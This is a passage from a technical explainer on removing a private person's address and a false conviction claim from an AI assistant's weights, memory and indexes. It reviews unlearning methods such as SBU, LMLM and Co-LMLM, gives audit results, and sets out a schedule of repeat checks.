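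The cause is unclear. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore removed answers, but according to a note on their main diagram, the memory held no record of the forgotten author. If the note is right, entries about other authors may have prompted the model to use what was left in its weights. They may also have shown it how a typical answer is worded, which would raise a score based on word overlap even if the facts were wrong. Reading the memory's contents would not show whether either of these happened.

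The engineers can test the effect of an entry by removing it and asking the same question again, as in the first version of Ana's story. They also need to monitor the complete assistant, since the model that looks best by itself may not be the best one to deploy.

### How a deleted fact returns

If the planning authority publishes the same document at a new URL, the company's crawler may index it under a new identifier, which a list of deleted identifiers won't catch. The company therefore has to compare the text of new entries with its protected record of Ana's address. The old document can also return under its old identifier, either from a restored backup or from a replica (a second copy of the database) that was offline during the deletion. In either case, the company should reapply its list of deletions before using the restored or reconnected copy.

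Conversations logged before the change contain the assistant's answers about Ana, possibly hundreds of them. If the company trains the next version of the model on these logs, the fact it has just tried to remove moves from the logs into the weights. A log kept under a legal hold carries the same risk if somebody later copies it into a training collection.

A fact can also return to a store from the weights. Suppose a user asks an unusual question, the model produces Ana's address, and the assistant saves the answer as a memory. Later conversations retrieve that memory, and their logs may end up in training data. A test can start the same cycle. Saleh and colleagues account for this in AfterDeleteBench. An auditor questions an agent after a deletion, and the software may write the agent's answer into memory. The question is then asked again in a new session without the transcript. The company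 should therefore run its own tests with memory writing switched off and keep the transcripts out of training.

Removed information can sometimes reappear legitimately. Ana's specification allows users to type her address into their own chats, and a new report about a conviction goes to a human reviewer. Xu and colleagues recommend applying the original policy at each later check to distinguish forbidden reappearances from permitted ones. An alarm should therefore record both that the text appeared and where it came from.

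### Cleaning weights and memory together

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this circulation between weights and memory "backflow" and proposes a method to stop it, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU). SBU cleans the memory first. It blocks retrieval of the target entries, uses a record of dependencies to find the items that rely on them, and deletes those that have no other source. It marks affected reflections as out of date and keeps items that other entries still support. It then deletes the target entries and their embeddings.

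Only then does SBU train the weights, so that retrieved text can't teach the model the target again during training. The training minimises

prediction error on the retain set + λ · T² · KL(current model ‖ random model),

where the second part covers the forget set. The random model has untrained weights, so its predictions are close to uniform. Matching it should make the model uncertain about the target, whereas gradient ascent tends to make a model confidently wrong. λ sets the strength of the forgetting, and T smooths both models' predictions before the comparison.

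The researchers tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. They reported the following results for 100 target questions from a set of medical exams.

| Version | Target questions correct (%) | Unseen questions correct (%) | Membership test (0.5 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Memory cleaned only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weights trained only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
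| SBU | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

The model still answered 73% of the target questions correctly, but a model with good medical knowledge can answer these multiple-choice questions without having seen them. The original model did slightly better on unseen questions than on the targets, so a model that had never trained on the targets might also get about 90% of them right. By that standard, SBU made the model worse at the target questions than it should be. We can infer almost nothing from the 73% about how often a private fact would leak.

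The membership test is more relevant. A score of 0.5 means an attacker does no better than chance at telling which questions were in the training data. SBU came closest to 0.5, which supports cleaning both the weights and the memory. In a separate test of the memory, retrieval of the target entries fell from 100% to 0%.

The tests didn't establish that SBU prevents backflow over time. The researchers stored information, queried it, deleted it and checked the result. As Xu and colleagues point out, they didn't retest the deletion after a later update, such as new training or a rebuilt index. A better test for Ana's purposes would use invented addresses, which nobody could guess from general knowledge, and continue through several rounds of conversation and training.

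The company should still clean the stores and block new copies before it trains the weights, then check the stores and weights again.

### A schedule of repeat checks

Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the original tests after specific changes, including further training, new removal requests and index rebuilds. Regular checks are also necessary, because users and websites can add text at any time. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for a request like Ana's.

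| When | Check | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant saves an entry | Compare it with the protected record of the address; look for claims about a conviction | Hold the entry for review |
| Every day | Count the filter's blocks; collect 300 answers from a test copy with the filter off | Open the retrieval traces; repeat with every store off |
| Every week | Search the index, memories and caches for the street, the house number and Ana's name | Delete the entry and everything made from it; find its source |
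| After an index rebuild, a restored backup or a reconnected replica | Look up deleted identifiers and search the text before users have access | Keep the copy offline and reapply the deletions |
| Before any training run | Search the training data, including old logs and answers from earlier models | Remove the matches and record their source |
| After training, merging or compressing a model, or removing another person's data | Repeat the full acceptance test, including the recovery tests and the control | Keep the previous version in use |
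| Every three months | Try new questions; read the entries about Ana together; check outside websites; plant an invented fact to confirm that the alarms work | Revise the tests and the inventory |
| When Ana or a user reports a problem | Save the trace and the model version, then reproduce the answer | Turn on a temporary filter before looking for the cause |

The engineers should run the daily questions through the complete assistant as well as the model alone. They should keep the schedule going for as long as the company runs the assistant, the period given in Ana's specification. If Ana asks, they should give her the date and result of the latest full test.

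## Building models that keep their facts in a database

Ana's address has been harder to remove from the weights than from anywhere else, and the removal has been harder to check. The company could design its next model so that the weights don't learn such facts. The model would still learn language in the usual way, but it would look up particular facts in a database, where an engineer can find and delete them.

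### Early models with a store of text

kNN-LM, from 2020, attaches a store to an ordinary language model. For each position in a collection of text, the store holds the model's internal representation of the preceding words and the token that follows them. When the model writes, software finds the stored representations nearest to the current one, checks which tokens followed them, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

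p(token) = λ · p_store(token) + (1 − λ) · p_model(token).

RETRO, from 2022, retrieves passages similar to its input and feeds them into the model's layers through attention. Both designs also train the weights on ordinary text, so a fact can remain in the weights after its passage is deleted from the store.

SILO avoids the second copy for some text. Its developers trained the weights on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They kept legally risky material, such as copyrighted books, in a store that the model reads only while answering. If a publisher objects to a book's use, the developer can delete it from the store, and the weights were never trained on it. But SILO sorts whole documents by licence, so a public planning document with Ana's address could count as safe and be used to train the weights.

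### How a Large Memory Language Model learns to look things up

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) separates individual facts instead of documents. The weights should learn general patterns, for example that people have a date and place of birth, while the database holds the particular dates and places. Later papers call these models Limited Memory Language Models, and both names are shortened to LMLM.

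A language model first extracts facts from the training text in the form (entity, relation) → value, for example (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. To build this model, the researchers had GPT-4o mark up a small set of passages and filtered out unreliable markings. They then trained a model with 8 billion weights on the rest and used it to mark up a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced 54.6 million records, or triplets, covering 9.5 million entities.

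Software inserts a lookup into the text just before each fact. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes roughly "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769". The actual text uses special markers instead of the brackets and arrow.

The model then trains on this text from random weights, with one change to the usual loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token | preceding text),

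where the sum leaves out the returned values and the marker that closes each lookup. The date still counts where it appears in the sentence itself, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup and has little reason to memorize it.

When the trained model answers a question, it writes an entity and a relation, and software compares their embedding with those of the stored records. If the closest record has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, the software inserts that record's value and the model continues writing. Otherwise, the software returns "unknown".

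Leaving the value out of training protects only that value. Suppose a web page says "Ana Rovik was convicted of fraud". The database would hold "fraud", but the model would still train on the words "was convicted of". After the company deletes the record, the model might still be more likely to output that Ana has a conviction, without naming the offence.

Word order matters too, because the model can look up a fact only after the text has named both the entity and the relation. From "The old schoolhouse is home to Ana Rovik", the software would probably make a record with the schoolhouse as the entity and Ana as the answer. The model would then train on her address like any other text, because the address would be part of the query.

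### Accuracy and deletion in the first tests

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on FactScore, which breaks a generated biography into separate claims and measures what share of them a trusted source supports. An ordinary model with 382 million weights scored 14.0%. An LMLM of the same size, trained on the same articles, scored 31.9% with its database and 12.8% without it. Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many weights, scored 34.0%. The comparison with Llama favours the LMLM, because the LMLM trained only on Wikipedia, which is good preparation for writing biographies. Moving facts out of the weights did not harm general language skills, as the LMLM averaged 37.8% on five tests and the ordinary model averaged 37.7%.

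The researchers tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They started from a model with a billion weights, trained it on the marked-up questions and answers, then deleted the records for 5% of the data. Forget quality rose above 0.05, the usual threshold for success, and the model lost no utility. The deletion needed no further training or retain set. NPO, the strongest training method they compared, reduced the model's utility.

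Two features of this test made success easier. First, GPT-4o marked up all the TOFU data, and the researchers assumed that the database then contained every fact, which no company can assume about web pages. Second, the researchers left the values returned by the database out of their probability scores. They caution that these scores are not directly comparable with those of other methods, and TOFU calculates forget quality from such scores. The result shows that deletion can be quick and leave the rest of the model intact, but it is weaker evidence that the weights hold none of the deleted facts.

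### An audit of 12,228 deletions

In July 2026, Arya Raeesi and Hanna Roed published *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, which examines where a correct answer comes from after a deletion. They used the released LMLM with 382 million weights and asked it each question with the database in three different states.

| State | Record of the fact | Retrieval | Likely source of a correct answer |
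|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Present | On | The record |
| DEL-ON | Deleted | On | Another record, or the weights |
| DEL-OFF | Deleted | Off | The weights |

Each deletion removed the record and every equivalent version of it under other names. The model then answered with retrieval on (DEL-ON) and off (DEL-OFF). A correct answer in DEL-OFF counts as parametric leakage. A correct answer only in DEL-ON counts as retrieval-mediated, because retrieval must have helped.

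The audit used 100 facts from the released database and twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports. Raeesi and Roed built four versions of the small database for each subject. The Base version has one plain record per fact, and Alias stores the facts under alternative names. Collision adds records about the same entity with different answers, such as the largest city of the United States alongside its capital. Noise adds records about other entities that lead to the same answer. Together, the databases supplied 2,038 target facts, and six wordings of each question gave 12,228 deletions.

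With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 cases (0.11%). With retrieval on, the rate depended on the database.

| Database | Deleted answers that survived (%) |
|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | 0.7 |
| Base | 3.7 |
| Alias | 6.2 |
| Collision | 7.2 |
| Noise | 13.6 |

In one example from a Noise database, the researchers deleted the record that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States. Another record still listed the city as the seat of the "Government of United States", and the model used it to recover the answer. The model could recover Ana's address in the same way from a record about "the applicant for the schoolhouse extension". The wording of the question mattered less, with averages ranging from 6.1% for fill-in-the-blank prompts to 9.9% for direct questions.

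Results differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In the Noise database about countries, about 35% of the deleted answers survived. In the one about politicians, hardly any did, but the model also failed there with every record in place, as it almost always did on two of the sports databases. These three databases supplied 480 of the 2,038 targets, and deleting a fact doesn't test deletion if the model couldn't produce the fact beforehand. The figure for the released database is also uncertain, because it comes from four correct answers out of 600.

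The audit's software probably increased the number of survivors by returning the closest record even when none reached the similarity threshold of 0.6. The original system returned "unknown" in that case. A stricter system might rebuild fewer answers, and it would also give fewer wrong answers taken from other records. In the Collision example, the model gave New York City as the capital after the capital's record was gone. If the company deleted Ana's record and the software always returned the closest match, a user who asked for her address might get a neighbour's.

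Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator, not the model, largely determines how complete a deletion is. The Base result raises a doubt about this, because 3.7% of the answers survived deletion even though those databases had no deliberate second route to an answer. Some facts may have shared a value, as when two politicians belong to the same party. But a loosely related record might also have prompted the model to use something in its weights. The audit rules this out only because the model almost never answered correctly with retrieval off, so the conclusion depends on how well that test measures what the weights contain.

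### What a failure without the database means

A model trained to look facts up might fail without its database because it has lost its usual way of answering. A result in the original paper gives reason to suspect this. Zhao and colleagues tested the 382-million-weight design on T-REx, a set of statements with the last word or phrase missing. With the database off, it completed 38.5% of them correctly, far more than the 0.11% in the audit, though less than the ordinary model's 52.0%.

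Part of the gap comes from scoring. On T-REx, an answer counts if the right words appear among its first five words. In the audit, the whole answer had to match, so "Paris, the largest city in France" would pass the first test and fail the second. When the model had to continue a sentence about a country, using the Base database with retrieval off, it scored no exact matches, but its answers contained, on average, 18% of the words in the correct answers. Country facts often have one-word answers, so a sizeable minority of the replies marked wrong may have contained the right answer.

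The model's training could also hide facts stored in its weights. In the audit's example of a DEL-OFF answer, the settings encouraged the model to start lookups, and retrieval returned "unknown". A model that has learned to copy whatever a lookup returns may then fail to give the right answer even if its weights favour it. On T-REx, by contrast, the model continued in ordinary text when a lookup found no match.

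The 38.5% score has the opposite weakness, because it includes guesses. In one T-REx item, the model has to give the occupation of Jaideep Sahni, described as Indian and born in 1968. The answer is "actor", which a model might guess without having read anything about him. But some of the score may be real memory, because the software that marks up the training text misses some facts, and the model learns those in the usual way.

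Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked lookups more directly in *Co-LMLM*. They built a related model with 360 million weights and prevented it from writing the marker that starts a lookup, so it had to answer in plain text. It completed 27.4% of the T-REx statements, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same articles. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it scored 13.5% and the ordinary model 16.2%. The small difference on PopQA is weak evidence, because even an ordinary model of this size can answer few of the questions. The T-REx result suggests that moving facts to a database leaves noticeably fewer of them in the weights, though some remain.

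The best evidence for a case like Ana's comes from TOFU, a dataset of invented facts, which a model can't guess. Zhao and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the values in these facts as it trained on them. The values soon became easy to predict under ordinary training, but stayed hard to predict throughout when they were left out of the loss.

These findings are compatible. Leaving values out of the loss seems to prevent much of the memorization, especially of rare facts that the software marks correctly. The remaining correct answers on T-REx are probably a mix of guesses and facts that the software missed. The audit's 0.11% is a reasonable estimate of how often this model states a deleted fact word for word when its lookups fail, but not of how much an attacker could recover. To measure that, the engineers would have to block lookups and run the full set of recovery tests.

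### Lookups without triplets

Co-LMLM also removes the need to express each fact as a triplet. Its database stores short pieces of text exactly as they appear in a document, such as "the old schoolhouse", and links each one to its source. The model writes a marker, and software searches the database using the model's internal representation f at that point, rather than a query in words.

To teach the model to search, the researchers paired each marked fact with a question that the fact answers. The training adds a second loss that moves f towards q, the representation of the matching question, and away from the other questions in the batch:

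matching loss = − log [exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · qₖ / τ)].

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The researchers average this loss with the same loss in the other direction, from question to fact. As before, the ordinary training loss leaves out the fact.

The largest version was trained on 90 billion tokens of web text. With a database of about 240 million Wikipedia entries, it answered 21.7% of SimpleQA, a hard set of short factual questions, while an ordinary model trained on the same text answered 1.3%. On TOFU, forget quality was again above 0.05 after the entries were deleted, and utility did not fall, though this test also left the stored facts out of its probability scores.

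Because each entry would link to its source, the company could list every entry from the planning document and delete them together. It would still have to search for copies that came from other documents.

After an entry is deleted, a search for it can return the wrong entry instead. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the model's answers on PopQA and found that 45 were wrong. In 32 of those, the search returned the wrong entry, and in 12 the model never searched for the right thing. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer's name and a description of a photography magazine. To avoid giving out someone else's address, the company could replace Ana's entry with a standard refusal and use the same refusal for every private address. A search about her home would then find a close match that discloses nothing and doesn't single her out.

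### Facts in removable pieces of the weights

*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, October 2026) keeps facts in weights but makes each one removable. The method leaves a finished model with 3 billion weights unchanged and adds a small unit of new weights for each fact, so deleting the unit deletes the fact. Each unit has a key made from the question it answers. When a new question arrives, software compares the question's representation with all the keys and gives more influence to the units with the closest keys.

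They tested this on facts from TOFU, divided into a set to forget and a set to retain.

| Stage | Recall of the forget set | Recall of the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding the units | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| After adding the units | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| After deleting the forget set's units | 0.01 | 0.97 |

After deletion, recall returned to the level of the model before it had the facts, which gives this comparison a good control. The original weights were never trained on those facts, so an attacker should find little to recover. Even so, Siavoshian and colleagues warn that the test doesn't prove every trace is gone. In a more complex version of the system, deletion changed accuracy on the retained facts by up to 4.4 percentage points.

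Like other modules added to a finished model, the units can't remove anything that the original weights already hold.

The main experiment in *Engram Injection*, which used a different set-up, gives another reason to prefer a database for facts that change. The researchers taught models two dated versions of a fact, such as a person's preference before and after a change, then asked about both periods, giving the current time as numbers. Models with the facts in their weights got both answers right for none of the 62 pairs, while a model that retrieved dated records did so for all 62. In the version meant to combine removable units with a choice of date, the software selected the right fact and period for only 22% of questions.

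For the fraud claim, the company would therefore do better with a dated record than with an added unit of weights.

### What the separation costs

None of these experiments shows that the approach works for a modern assistant. The largest LMLM trained from scratch had 382 million weights, and the largest Co-LMLM had 360 million. Commercial models are far larger and learn more from each exposure to a fact, so they might memorize more of the facts that the software fails to mark.

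Marking up the text is a large job. For Co-LMLM, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark up 60,000 documents, then used those to train two smaller models to mark up the rest. Another AI model checked the markup in excerpts from 25 Wikipedia articles and found 723 facts, of which 19, or 2.6%, were unmarked. At that rate, a collection that yields 240 million entries would also contain several million unmarked facts. Some of the practice questions also revealed facts that the model was supposed to look up. Either kind of error could put Ana's address into the weights.

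Ghosal and colleagues avoid this work in NULLs, the design that gives each source its own selection of neurons. Training needs only a label for each source, not a mark on each fact. But nobody can read the neurons to find out what they contain, so the company would have to know which pages to remove.

Lookups also slow the model down. When Feldman and colleagues built a version that wrote each query as a question, preparing one lookup took 28.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.2 milliseconds using the internal representation. For an answer with 20 lookups, preparing them would take about 0.57 seconds with written questions and 0.04 seconds with the internal representation, plus the time needed to search the database.

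The database can be much larger than the model. The biggest Co-LMLM index had 2.2 billion entries. Their compressed representations, at 96 bytes each, take up about 210 gigabytes, not counting the text, while the model's weights would fit in less than one gigabyte. Storing each fact in a separate unit of weights takes even more space. At about 220 kilobytes per fact, as in *Engram Injection*, the 54.6 million records of the original LMLM would take up about 12 terabytes.

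Much of a model's knowledge, such as how surveyors settle a boundary dispute or the reasons for doubting a witness, doesn't fit easily into triplets of an entity, a relation and a value. Co-LMLM's pieces of text are more flexible, but they are still short facts. For longer material, a model may need ordinary document retrieval. On T-REx, an ordinary model with 355 million weights scored 75.8% when given whole Wikipedia passages, while an LMLM of the same size scored 58.7%. On FactScore, the LMLM scored higher, at 23.9% against 20.1%.

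Feldman and colleagues found that the two approaches work well together, with retrieved passages raising Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score from 21.7% to 27.8%. For Ana, however, adding passages would also bring back the document index and the problems that can occur when the company cleans it.

Training Co-LMLM to behave as an assistant changes the internal representations it uses to search its database, so the stored entries may no longer match its searches. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the entries. The developer also needs to mark up the text used for this later training, including any old conversations that contain Ana's address.

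### Ana's records in such a model

To remove the address from an LMLM, the company would search for it in all three parts of every record. A search for Ana's name alone would miss the record that leads from the schoolhouse to its resident, and the one about the applicant for an extension. Raeesi and Roed suggest storing alternative names and wordings as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion covers them all. They also suggest deleting records whose embeddings are very close to the target's. A person would need to check those records first, because they may contain facts about Ana's neighbours that the company has to keep.

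Changing a value in the database is not enough to correct the fraud claim, because the model may write "Ana Rovik was convicted of" before it starts a lookup. A lookup result of "none" would then come too late. The developer should correct the false pages before training and add a record that Ana has no convictions. The engineers should also test answers that the model writes without a lookup.

The extra work could be worthwhile for an assistant that has to handle many such requests. The company could start by moving into the database the facts that people are most likely to ask it to delete or correct, such as home addresses, birth dates and criminal records. Facts such as the capital of France could stay in the weights.
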